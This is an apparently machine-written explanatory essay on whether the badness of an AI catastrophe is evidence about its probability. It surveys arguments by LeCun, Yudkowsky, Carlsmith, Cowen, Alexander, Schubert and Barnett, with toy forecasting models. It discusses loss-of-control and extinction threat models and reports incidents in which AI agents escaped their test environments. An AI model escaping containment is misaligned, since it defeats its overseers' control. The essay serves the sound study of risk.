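# Using the badness of a catastrophe as evidence about its probability in AI risk forecasting

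## What it means to call a catastrophe too bad to happen

Some AI researchers warn that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control and kill most or all people. One reply is that such an outcome is too terrible to happen. This reply raises the question of when, if ever, the badness of an outcome is evidence about its probability. The same question arises for any disaster people can foresee, such as a flood or a nuclear war, but it is harder to answer for AI because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency.

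Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a short version of the reply at a press event in Paris in June 2023. As Taylor reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023), he called the idea of a grave threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". He said that any such system would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it."

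A listener can take that last remark in several ways. It may mean that the outcome is too awful to occur. It may be a prediction that engineers will notice the danger and hold back. Someone who thinks world-ending events are very rare may hear it as one more reason to doubt this one. "You just don't" can also state a rule that many people break, as in "you just don't drink and drive".

### Severity, credence, forecast and safety case

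Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. Everyday talk of "risk" blurs the two, but Article 3 of the EU's AI Act distinguishes them, defining risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Researchers can also measure severity on its own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, used a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and defined each level for several kinds of harm.

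A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim, given what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates this with beliefs of different strengths: a person can be sure of being alive now, fairly confident of living until the next conference, and less confident that the talk there will go well. Two people with different information can hold different credences about the same claim without either having made a mistake. A forecast is a credence about a future event, stated for others to use, preferably with a date attached.

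A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers keep a safety case up to date from early development until they retire the system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies the same definition to AI. Each claim in a safety case needs supporting evidence, so it matters whether "this failure would be intolerable" can ever serve as evidence that the failure is unlikely.

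### Four claims that sound alike

The simplest version of the inference is "It is too bad, so it will not happen." Its premise is about how terrible an outcome would be and its conclusion is about whether the outcome will occur, with nothing to connect the two. LeCun's words do not quite fit this reading, because he mentions a way the danger could be avoided, which is that people realize it exists and refrain.

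The most natural reading of LeCun is the prevention argument, "It is so bad that people will stop it." This argument relies on a factual claim about human behaviour to get from the badness to the conclusion. People have to see the danger in time, want to avert it, and be able to, and any of these conditions can fail. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility that some operators will not grasp the size of the danger, or will grasp it and still judge the gamble worth taking. If several companies can build the system, the "you" in LeCun's sentence has to cover all of them.

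The size argument is that a catastrophe so large must be rare. It rests on the claim that events become less common as they get bigger. It needs no assumption about anyone's motives, so it would apply equally to asteroid strikes in the age of the dinosaurs. A listener would have to add this argument to LeCun's remark. The closest thing to it in the Paris talk is a comparison with turbojets, which did not exist in 1930 and which engineers later made very reliable, but that comparison is about how technologies mature rather than the size of a catastrophe.

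"It is so bad that the rules forbid it" leads to a different kind of conclusion, about what people may do. Bengio and colleagues reason this way when they describe the severity of losing control of AI as extreme and its likelihood as very hard to ascertain. They conclude that the precautionary principle applies and that developers should evaluate the risks carefully before taking them. Severity here affects how much caution to demand, or the standard of proof (how strong the evidence must be before anyone accepts a claim of safety). A rule can also make a disaster less likely if people obey it, but anyone who relies on that is making the prevention argument and needs some evidence that people will obey.

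### When severity is evidence

A simple test separates the cases. Let O be the outcome, s its severity, and K everything else that a person knows. Severity is evidence about O for that person only if

P(O | s, K)

changes when s changes. In words: hold the rest of one's knowledge fixed, imagine that the outcome would be far worse or far milder, and ask whether the probability ought to move. If it ought to, there must be some connection in the world between how bad the outcome is and whether it happens.

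An outcome's severity can be connected to its probability in two ways. People may try to prevent an outcome because it would be severe, and their efforts may make it less likely. The prevention argument relies on this connection. Alternatively, a common cause may determine both how bad the outcome is and how often it occurs, as the physics of a fault line determines both the size and the frequency of its earthquakes. The size argument needs a common cause of this kind.

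In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord draws a related contrast between two pieces of good news about climate change. Efforts to cut emissions have lowered the danger by moving the world away from the worst of the standard emissions scenarios. Over roughly the same years, climate scientists narrowed their likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. That also reduced the estimated chance of extreme warming, but only because scientists had learned more about how sensitive the climate already was. Anyone who lowers their probability for an outcome because it would be so bad should be able to say whether they think people reduced the danger or it was always smaller than it looked.

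Both connections share a limit, which philosophers call screening off. Glymour, Spirtes and Scheines (1991), in *Causal inference*, state it for chains: if A causes C only through B, then A and C are statistically independent once B is given. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach used the term for common causes. In the example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* sets out, two effects of one cause go together in general, yet within the cases where the cause is present they are independent, and likewise where it is absent. Apply this to disasters. Write H for the hazard, meaning the ways in which things can go wrong and how often they would do so if left alone, and E for the efforts to prevent it. If severity is connected with the outcome only through these, then

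P(O | s, H, E) = P(O | H, E).

Once a person knows the hazard and the efforts, severity adds nothing.

Suppose there are two identical valves, one on a garden hose and one on a tank of toxic gas at a chemical plant. Without maintenance, each has a 1% chance of sticking open in any year. A stuck valve wastes $10 of water on the hose but does $100 million of damage at the plant. Suppose also that regular inspection catches 90% of faults before they matter, and that 80% of such plants carry it out. The table gives the chance of failure that an observer should assign to each valve.

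| What the observer knows | Hose valve | Plant valve |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody inspects either valve | 1% | 1% |
| The plant inspects, the gardener does not | 1% | 0.1% |
| Both inspect | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The gardener does not inspect; the plant's practice is unknown | 1% | 0.28% |

If the two valves are equally well maintained, they are equally likely to fail, even though the consequences differ by a factor of ten million. Severity doesn't change the probability of failure, but it greatly affects how much each owner should spend, because the expected loss is 10 cents a year for the gardener and $1 million a year for the plant.

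With better maintenance at the plant, the more dangerous valve fails less often. Danger and reliability are correlated here only because the plant inspects its valve. If the gardener adopted the same routine, the hose valve would become just as reliable, and if the plant cancelled its inspections, its valve's failure rate would return to 1%.

Severity affects the estimate only in the last row. The observer knows only that the valve holds back toxic gas and that most such plants inspect, and so averages over the two possibilities: 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28%. Learning that the valve belongs to a plant and not to a hose gives this observer a good reason to expect it to hold, but the evidence is weak, and one phone call to the plant would supersede it. More than 70% of the 0.28% comes from the one plant in five that does not inspect, which is the case where reasoning from severity goes wrong.

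The result of the test therefore depends on what K already includes. Someone who knows nothing about how an AI developer tests and contains its systems might reasonably be somewhat reassured by the developer's strong reasons to be careful. Those reasons offer much less reassurance to someone who has examined the tests and containment, and would offer none if the examination were complete. Such examinations are seldom complete, since a safety budget or published policy shows only part of the developer's effort, and severity may still help a little in estimating the rest.

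A catastrophe's badness can also be a reason to raise the estimate of its probability. A chemical that makes a leak deadly may also corrode the seal, in which case a deadly leak is more likely than a harmless one. A saboteur choosing between the two valves would pick the one at the plant because its failure would do more harm.

### Warnings and forecasts

Many disputes about AI risk depend on the difference between conditional warnings and all-things-considered forecasts. A conditional warning is a claim about what will happen if nobody acts to prevent it. An all-things-considered forecast is a probability that already accounts for how people will respond to the danger.

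Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) includes both a conditional and an unconditional forecast. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, meaning better ways of making an AI's aims match human intentions. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Someone could fully accept Christiano's conditional forecast and still think extinction very unlikely, because they expect that nobody will build superintelligence without more robust alignment.

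Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a conditional claim, quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, about what would follow if any group built a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans, and presents them as possibilities people can work to avoid. The reply "you just don't build it" denies that anyone will build such a system, but doesn't address what would happen if someone did. LeCun also disputes what would happen, by pointing to the off switch, but that is a separate disagreement and needs separate evidence.

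Simple arithmetic links the two kinds of statement. Suppose a disaster has a 50% chance of happening if nobody acts and a 5% chance if people do, and there is an 80% chance that they will act. The all-things-considered probability is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%. A campaigner who warns of 50% and a forecaster who announces 14% may agree about everything. The prevention argument is a fair correction to anyone who mistakes the campaigner's number for a forecast. But the forecaster's number already accounts for people's response, so using the argument to lower it counts that response twice, unless there is a reason to think action is more likely or more effective than the forecaster assumed.

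Publishing a forecast can also change the response that the forecaster is trying to account for. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing always works. If the forecaster announces 90%, the policymakers act and few people fall ill. If the forecaster announces 30%, they do nothing and many people fall ill. No single probability is correct once it is published. The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing two conditional forecasts, one of many infections without distancing and one of few infections with it. Both remain correct whatever the policymakers decide, provided that the forecast affects infections only through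 that decision. Under that condition, the decision again screens off the outcome from the forecast.

Such traps may be uncommon outside stylised cases. A reader commenting on the essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that if people respond gradually, rather than all at once at a threshold, some forecast will always be consistent with its own effects. Suppose a disaster has a 90% chance of happening if nobody hears a forecast, and the efforts prompted by a forecast lower that chance by half the announced figure. Then announcing 60% lowers the chance by 30 percentage points, to exactly 60%.

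The essay suggests that at least some of the wide spread in estimates of AI risk comes from people assuming different responses without saying so, with some expecting strict regulation and heavy spending on safety and others expecting neither. This is plausible, though the essay doesn't measure how much of the spread it would explain. The assumption is easy to state. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated severity under an explicit "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations carry on as now and add no new AI-specific safeguards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a practical reason for doing the same with probabilities, since a decision-maker can learn little from a bare 20% forecast about whether any particular action would change the figure. For Hubinger's estimate, that would mean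 giving at least two numbers, one for a decade in which the companies carry on as they are and one for a decade in which governments or the companies themselves restrain them.

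## The case that the inference is a fallacy

Call the simplest of the four claims, "It is too bad, so it will not happen", the bare inference. Written out for AI, it has one premise and a conclusion:

1. If AI killed everyone, that would be terrible beyond comparison.
2. Therefore AI will not kill everyone.

A person can accept the first line and deny the second without contradiction. Getting from one to the other takes a further premise, such as "Things that would be terrible beyond comparison do not happen." With that premise the argument is valid, meaning the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Critics say nobody has good reason to believe the extra premise, and that people who find the inference persuasive often haven't noticed that they rely on this premise.

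### From "ought not" to "is not"

Logic textbooks call this an appeal to consequences. The arguer rejects a claim because its truth would be unwelcome: "If P, then Q; Q is undesirable; therefore P is false." A listener can easily mistake this for the valid pattern "If P, then Q; Q is false; therefore P is false", because only one word differs.

In a famous English case from 1980, six men convicted of the 1974 Birmingham pub bombings were trying to sue the police, who they said had beaten them into confessing. Lord Denning, one of the country's most senior judges, reasoned that if the men won, the police must have lied and used violence, and the convictions must be wrong. He called this "such an appalling vista" that the case should go no further. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 1991. Strictly, Denning decided only the practical question of whether the case should proceed, but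 stopping it left the police account standing as if he had found it true.

Bernard Davis, a bacterial physiologist at Harvard, named this kind of inference in *The moralistic fallacy* (1978), a *Nature* article opposing demands to forbid some kinds of scientific knowledge. He was thinking of human behavioural genetics, which some people wanted to suppress for fear of what it might imply about equality. In passages reproduced in Thingfinder's *But it has also reactivated an old threat to science* (2019), Davis argues that closing a field on moral grounds freezes what people know about it, and so amounts to "an illogical effort to derive an 'is' from an 'ought'". He saw this as the reverse of the naturalistic fallacy, in which someone concludes that a thing is good because it is natural.

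Writers now use Davis's term for any step from "this ought not to be so" to "this is not so", which includes "AI ought not to kill everyone, so it won't." Davis wanted racial justice to rest on moral conviction, not on factual assumptions that a discovery might overturn. Similarly, a person can hold that human extinction would be intolerable whatever its probability, and learning that the probability is high would not require them to give up any moral belief.

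One difference between the AI case and Denning's is that a future event can depend on what people want, if they act on it. Whether the police had lied was already settled when Denning wrote, and nobody's wishes could change it. People's efforts to prevent a future catastrophe might link its badness to its probability, but anyone arguing from one to the other still has to show that they do.

### A universe with no check on the result

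In *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky attacks the missing premise with a thought experiment. He starts from his own earlier feeling that human extinction was "not allowed". This was more a persistent sense that things would come right in the end, and he never held it as a belief he could state.

He compares two universes. In one, a benevolent God lets people suffer a good deal but steps in when things get bad enough, just as loving parents let a child learn from mistakes but won't let a toddler wander under a car. In that universe, the bare inference works for any outcome beyond God's threshold, though nobody knows exactly where that threshold lies.

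Yudkowsky builds the other universe from the Game of Life, mathematician John Conway's grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a cell with three live neighbours is alive, a cell with two stays as it was, and every other cell is dead. The grid can carry out any computation, so in principle some patterns in it could be thinking creatures, including tyrants and their victims. Yudkowsky asks what would follow, under these rules, from a given starting grid. The answer is a mathematical fact that even God could not change without breaking logic. The rules only count neighbours, so nothing in them prevents an innocent creature from being tortured to death.

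Yudkowsky thinks that the laws of physics determine what happens, regardless of how bad the result is. So when someone feels that a horror could not happen, he wants them to ask who or what would prevent it.

Yudkowsky's argument requires only that an outcome's badness can't prevent it by itself. The thought experiment doesn't show that catastrophe is likely. People are part of the same physical world, and some care a great deal about outcomes, and he allows that they could "build some guardrails".

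He is less convincing when he explains why other people believe what they do. He says many atheists still reason as if some things were not allowed to happen, and his example is the view that the Second World War would have happened even without Hitler. He attributes this view mainly to a refusal to accept that so many deaths could depend on one chance conception. But a historian who holds it may point to the Versailles settlement and the Depression, and the historian's motives don't affect whether those are good reasons. The arguments of people who doubt that AI will kill everyone should also be judged on their merits, whatever the motives behind them.

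The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates a rule of inquiry from a judgement about how far to trust particular parents, institutions or natural processes, two things that Yudkowsky tends to conflate. According to Carlsmith (2024), in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, someone who wants to see the world as it is cannot rule out a hypothesis because it would be "too horrible". Such a person gives some probability to everything the evidence leaves open, which includes some horrible things. How far to trust is an empirical question, and the evidence might favour trust. An inquirer could look around and end up 99.3% confident that all will be well, to use Carlsmith's figure, without committing any fallacy. Yudkowsky looked and concluded otherwise, but his conclusion does not follow from the rule of inquiry alone.

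Carlsmith also describes what a believer loses by giving up God. If a perfect being made everything, then whatever exists is good at some level, even when nobody can see how. Without that being, a claim that some part of the world is good needs evidence like any other claim. He doesn't replace the presumption of goodness with a presumption of badness. How likely a good result is depends on what counts as good. Shaking a box of sand is very unlikely to produce a good result if that means a sandcastle, but almost certain to if it means only that nothing suffers. Much of the disagreement in the AI debate is about whether human survival alongside very capable AI is more like the sandcastle.

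Pessimists can make the same mistake in reverse. *Notes on deep atheism* (Nielsen, 2025) describes how personal tragedy, or an encounter with nature's brutality, can shift someone's instinctive stance towards the universe rather than their beliefs about it. If that person then reasons that extinction will probably happen because it would be terrible, their inference is as bad as the optimist's.

### What would repair the inference

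To make the bare inference work, one would have to add a power that tracks the good: something that registers how bad an outcome would be and prevents it if it is bad enough. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe if there is no such guardian, and let g be a person's credence that a guardian exists and would prevent this particular outcome. Then

P(O) = (1 − g) × p.

If someone gives the catastrophe a 20% chance without a guardian, and gives a guardian a 10% chance of stepping in to prevent it, their overall estimate should be 18%. To get close to zero, they would have to be almost certain that the guardian would step in. A worse outcome lowers the estimate only if it makes the guardian more likely to do so.

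Some religious people state this premise openly. At a 2009 House hearing on climate change, John Shimkus, a Republican congressman from Illinois, read out God's promise to Noah and said that the earth would end only when God decided. His argument is better than the bare inference because he specifies what will stop the disaster. We can then ask whether God exists and how bad a disaster must be before he prevents it. If God exists, he permitted the Black Death and the Holocaust, so believers would need some further reason, such as scripture, to think he would prevent human extinction.

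Commenters on the online essay *Memetic Judo #1* discussed the religious version. One suggested asking believers whether God gave humans free will, since rescuing people from their own bad choices would seem to take it away. Another replied that a firefighter who saves a life does not remove anyone's free will. The same commenter then imagined God stepping in by making a rogue AI crash from an arithmetic overflow once it had killed 2³¹ people, or about 2.1 billion. Humanity would survive, but building the AI would still have been a dreadful thing to do, so a promise that the species will survive does not mean that an AI system is safe.

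Faith in God doesn't usually justify doing nothing, either. Carlsmith cites the Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, who held that people are creatures, and so should be humble, but also creators, who must take responsibility and stand against evil. A commenter on *Memetic Judo #1* similarly argues that, in Christianity, anyone who thinks God would stop a catastrophe has a duty to try to stop it too. Other believers expect the world to end in an apocalypse, so their faith gives them no reason to think extinction unlikely.

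Carlsmith also finds a secular guardian in one version of moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. On this version, any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover these truths, as it would discover the truths of mathematics, and then act on them. An AI that started out wanting only to make paperclips would eventually reason its way to valuing friendship and beauty. Carlsmith says few moral realists rely on this. Many of them think an AI might know what was right and not care, much as people can agree that they should give money away and then keep it. But the stronger view at least implies that AIs will converge on the same morality as they get smarter, and evidence could bear on that prediction.

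### "We cannot know, so it will be fine"

A different argument for calm about AI starts from ignorance. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea of the changes they would bring. He thinks AI is equally unpredictable and recommends "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is unlikely. He called extinction from AI a distant possibility, like any other future we might imagine. He also suggested that people argue themselves into gloom because it is easier to destroy than to create, which makes stories of destruction easier to tell.

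In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander gave the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" to the error he saw in Cowen's essay, which is to reason that the situation is completely uncertain and therefore it will be fine. He considered three stronger arguments that Cowen might have meant. One is that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so the estimate should stay low until someone gives a strong argument for raising it. Alexander replied that the rate depends on what one counts. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, but a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier human ancestor about a dozen times, and by his count it wiped out its predecessor every time.

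Alexander rejected the argument that extinction has a 1% chance because it is just one of a hundred possibilities. He imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, and by this reasoning anyone could lower the estimated danger by thinking up more possibilities. He also rejected the argument that an unproven danger should be given zero probability. He compared it with doctors saying early in the Covid-19 pandemic that there was no evidence the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question. His own estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction was 33%.

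Cowen called this a "gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He said Alexander had ignored his main points, which were that AI development was happening anyway, that China would carry on if America stopped, and that people may have to see more of the technology before they can make it safer. He also complained that Alexander had left out Knightian uncertainty, in which there is no sound basis for any probability. Alexander acknowledged in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* that part of the dispute was over whether he had misunderstood Cowen.

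Cowen has a fair complaint, because much of his essay is about what to do. If AI development can't be stopped, the case for taking part in it might hold even if the risk were high. But he also called extinction a distant possibility, and Knightian uncertainty can't support that, because if no probability is well founded, a low one isn't either. Every specific scenario is unlikely, but many of them could end in extinction. If there are a hundred equally likely scenarios and thirty of them end with everyone dead, each has a 1% chance and extinction has a 30% chance.

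Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, makes a related reply in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He accepts Cowen's agnosticism for ordinary technology. But he thinks most outcomes are terrible once the intelligence steering events is no longer human, and that one can reach this conclusion while rejecting many of the detailed assumptions in the usual stories. This claim about AI needs its own defence, but it is the right kind of claim to set against Cowen's.

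Alexander says that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it 50%, but the probability depends on how the possibilities are divided. Extinction gets a half if they are "humanity survives" and "humanity dies out", but a third if they are "humanity flourishes", "humanity survives in misery" and "humanity dies out", so ignorance alone can't justify either a reassuring or an alarming number.

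People who say "we cannot know, so it will be fine" argue from ignorance rather than severity, and could say the same about a mild recession. People who say "it is too bad to happen" claim to know how bad the outcome would be and that the world excludes outcomes like that. It is hard to hold both positions at once, since someone who knows nothing about how AI will turn out doesn't know that anything will prevent the worst. In practice, both groups assume safety until someone disproves it.

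### Whether anyone reasons this way

Defenders of the optimists reply that hardly anyone argues directly from a catastrophe's badness to its improbability. LeCun mentioned an off switch and engineers who would hold back. Cowen did not appeal to badness at all. Even Yudkowsky, describing his own past optimism, says it was never an explicit belief. When someone says "they would never let that happen", a charitable listener will supply a causal premise and interpret this as the prevention argument.

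This is largely right as an account of what people publish. But when a listener supplies a premise, the speaker has not defended it, and the listener can be too generous. It is better to ask the speaker what would stop the catastrophe, and then whether they would worry more if that safeguard failed. A speaker might answer that engineers would notice the danger in time. If learning of engineers who did not notice makes the speaker less confident, they were making a causal argument all along. If they stay just as confident and name a new safeguard each time the last one fails, their confidence probably comes from how bad the outcome would be. Experiments on wishful thinking look for this influence in people who never state it.

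Whether the inference is a fallacy also depends on what makes an argument fallacious. In *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) examined three textbook cases: arguing from ignorance, arguing in a circle and the slippery slope. They showed that each has the same structure as arguments that people widely accept, and concluded that the bad examples fail because of their content. In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) presented a theory that uses probabilities to measure the strength of such arguments.

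The argument "No test has found this drug to be toxic, so it is safe" can be good or bad, depending on how likely the tests were to catch a toxic drug. Suppose a listener initially thinks the drug is 50% likely to be toxic, and the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would catch a toxic drug 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability of toxicity to about 5%. If they would catch it only 5% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 49%.

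The appeal to consequences was not one of their three cases, but the method extends to it. Imagine a record of 1,000 feared outcomes, of which 100 would have been terrible and 900 mild. Two of the terrible ones and 90 of the mild ones happened. Someone who knows only that an outcome is in the record should give it a 9.2% chance, and should lower this to 2% on learning that it would be terrible. Severity is good evidence for that person, but only because of the record. It is no use to someone who has no such record or whose case is unlike the ones in it.

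A Bayesian account of argument doesn't justify inferring a catastrophe's probability from its badness alone. On that account, the strength of an argument depends on what the listener already believes, so someone who is sure that a guardian prevents catastrophes will find "too bad to happen" overwhelmingly convincing. The question is then whether they have good grounds for believing in the guardian. Slippery slope arguments are different because they are usually about what to do, and the badness of an outcome is a legitimate reason for or against an action.

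A fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner about to send an old ship to sea, full of emigrants. The owner stifles his doubts about the ship by recalling its many safe voyages and telling himself that Providence would hardly fail to protect so many families. The ship sinks. Clifford argues that the owner would have been just as guilty if it had arrived safely, because his evidence gave him no right to his belief. His reasoning had no bearing on whether the ship was sound. Similarly, refuting the inference from a catastrophe's badness alone to its improbability removes one reason for thinking AI safe but doesn't supply a reason for thinking it dangerous. The main exception is when the argument comes from someone well placed to know of better reasons, such as an AI developer. It is a little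 worrying if a developer defending its system can offer nothing stronger.

### Hope as a reason to act

Some philosophers have defended believing something because the belief is beneficial. Blaise Pascal argued in the *Pensées* (1670) that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but that people should bet that he does because a believer risks a finite amount and may gain an infinite one. Pascal knew that people can't believe at will, so he advised doubters to behave as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, until they came to believe. He did not say that the possible gain made God's existence more probable. Someone might likewise cultivate a belief that AI will turn out well because it helps them sleep. That may be a good reason for them to hold the belief, but it isn't evidence about AI that a regulator could use.

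William James answered Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896). When a choice between beliefs is live, momentous and unavoidable, and the evidence cannot decide it, James held that a person may let their feelings decide. He also thought that some beliefs help make themselves true. In an earlier essay, he imagines a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a terrible leap. Confidence steadies the climber and makes a fall less likely.

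Hope could work like this for AI. Suppose safety researchers have a 60% chance of success if they think success is possible and keep working, but only 40% if they despair and stop. Hope then adds 20 percentage points, which a forecaster who knows the researchers are hopeful should include. But the forecast is still only 60%, and the gain comes from the researchers' work. The climber needs to believe that he can jump the gap, but believing that there was no gap would put him in great danger. Similarly, researchers who become convinced that catastrophe is impossible lose their reason to work on preventing it, and the chance of success falls back towards 40%. James's permission to believe also applies only where evidence cannot decide the matter, and people can gather evidence about an AI system by testing it.

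People can often act on hope without raising their credence. A patient can commit fully to a treatment that has a 10% chance of working and still say that the chance is 10%. Carlsmith recalls a winter gathering, shortly after Donald Trump's first election, where the speakers' message was "it might not be OK; we don't know". He was grateful that nobody offered comfort without evidence.

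## The case that people prevent what they can see is terrible

The mechanism in the prevention argument is that people would act to stop a catastrophe, because hardly anyone wants to die. How reassuring this is depends on how likely they are to succeed.

### Engineers who hold back

LeCun expanded on his Paris argument in a later interview for TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He compared switching on an untested superintelligence to building the first transatlantic jet and loading a thousand passengers before any test flight, which "would be stupid". He again expected careful engineering to make AI safe, as it had made aircraft safe. He proposed that engineers hard-wire objectives into the system so that it could not produce an output that broke its guardrails, and he thinks choosing the guardrails would be somewhat like drafting laws for people.

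The comparison with air travel improves on "you just don't build it" because it describes work that somebody would do. But TIME's editors added a note to the interview pointing out that the trial and error that made flying safe killed thousands of passengers. The industry could learn from each crash because plenty of people were left to investigate it. Engineers can also learn from small AI accidents, but nobody would be left to learn from one that killed everyone, so the comparison works only if small failures come before catastrophic ones.

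LeCun thinks people will prevent what they can see is terrible. At a press event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that AI improves gradually across many fields, so no system could suddenly appear and dominate humanity (Park 2026, iNews24). He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

Yann LeCun had recently told a reporter that he had "zero concerns" about a run of incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments. He called the incidents "totally preventable," blamed badly designed containment, and said that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

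If LeCun is right about the labs, they failed to prevent accidents that they could have prevented, so they are less able to contain a dangerous system than his general optimism suggests, at least until they hire better engineers. The incidents could still help his case if the labs learn from them. He is also calm for a separate reason, because he thinks current AI is not clever enough to control humanity. That claim is about the size of the danger before anyone responds to it, so it could be true even if the labs were hopeless at security.

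### Sleepwalkers

Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid them. He calls this sleepwalk bias, because the forecaster imagines everyone else sleepwalking into the disaster. One cause is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. Another is that people confuse conditional warnings with forecasts. His examples include Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do nothing to prevent a revolution, and the Y2K computer bug.

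A commenter compared Schubert's idea to the cartoonist Scott Adams's rule that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. Schubert, who claims only a tendency, replied that sleepwalk bias is one reason to think forecasts are too gloomy, and that stronger reasons might point the other way. He also conceded that people who study existential risk may have overcome the bias, or even overcorrected for it.

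Readers offered counterexamples, and Schubert then added five conditions under which people are more likely to sleepwalk:

1. The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
2. It is unclear whether the catastrophe will happen, or the people who could act cannot easily observe it. He suggests the 2008 financial crisis, and possibly human-level AI.
3. The danger is visible but not striking enough, especially to voters, to displace more immediate concerns, as with climate change.
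4. Conflict gets in the way, as before the First World War, or each party leaves the work to the others.
5. The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

A pessimist about AI could argue that all five apply. Matthew Barnett disputes the ones about noticing. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett, 2023), he criticises "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". He traces it to stories like one Yudkowsky told in a 2011 debate, where a small team in a basement builds a program that becomes superintelligent before the outside world sees anything unusual. Barnett expects AI to improve noticeably over years, which would give people time to demonstrate its failures and study them. He also thinks that people often listen to experts, and that not being killed by AI is a natural thing to care about.

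Barnett's evidence came from 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain held an international summit, and leading scientists signed a statement about extinction, all before AI had much effect on the economy. He gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Testers might, for example, question a model after altering its internal weights, or check its answers with a separate "lie detector" model.

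Barnett's evidence is stronger on whether people will pay attention to the danger than on whether they will succeed in preventing it. He admits that governments might act aggressively and achieve little, because they design the rules badly or the problem is too hard for any normal amount of regulation. He cites as a warning the 1998 US copyright law that made it illegal to bypass digital locks even when the copying was lawful. Governments can also reverse their policies, as when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025.

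### How much a response lowers the risk

A simple model shows how much these disagreements matter. Let h be the probability of the catastrophe if nobody responds to the danger, and r the chance that a response works. Then

p = h(1 − r), where r = (noticed in time) × (able to act) × (willing to pay).

Each factor is a probability given that the earlier steps have gone well, so "able to act" means the chance that people can fix the problem once they have noticed it. If a response would only reduce the danger, r can stand for the average share of the danger it removes.

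The table uses invented numbers, with h at 30% throughout.

| Situation | Noticed in time | Able to act | Willing to pay | r | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, visible danger | 90% | 80% | 80% | 58% | 13% |
| Sudden or hidden danger | 40% | 80% | 80% | 26% | 22% |
| Visible, but very hard to fix | 90% | 30% | 80% | 22% | 24% |
| Visible, but rivals are racing | 90% | 80% | 20% | 14% | 26% |

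In the first row, the response removes more than half the danger, so a forecaster who ignored it would estimate more than twice the actual danger. In each of the other rows, one weak factor leaves most of the danger in place. Schubert groups his first two conditions, and partly his third, under seeing the disaster in time, and the last two under being able to act. Willingness is a separate factor in the model because a company may be able to stop but not want to.

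To lower p to 1% from the same starting point, r would have to be about 97%, which requires each factor to be about 99%. Someone with no concerns at all must therefore be extremely confident in every part of the response, or think h was tiny to begin with.

The starting figure, h, has to be the risk without a response. The 13% in the first row already includes the response, so using it as h would count the response twice and give about 5%.

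Severity lowers p only by raising one of the three factors. It most obviously raises willingness, since people will do more to avoid a worse outcome. It may also raise people's ability to solve the problem, because a frightening problem attracts money and talent. Severity doesn't make a hidden flaw any easier to spot, though it may lead more people to look for it.

### Several chances to stop

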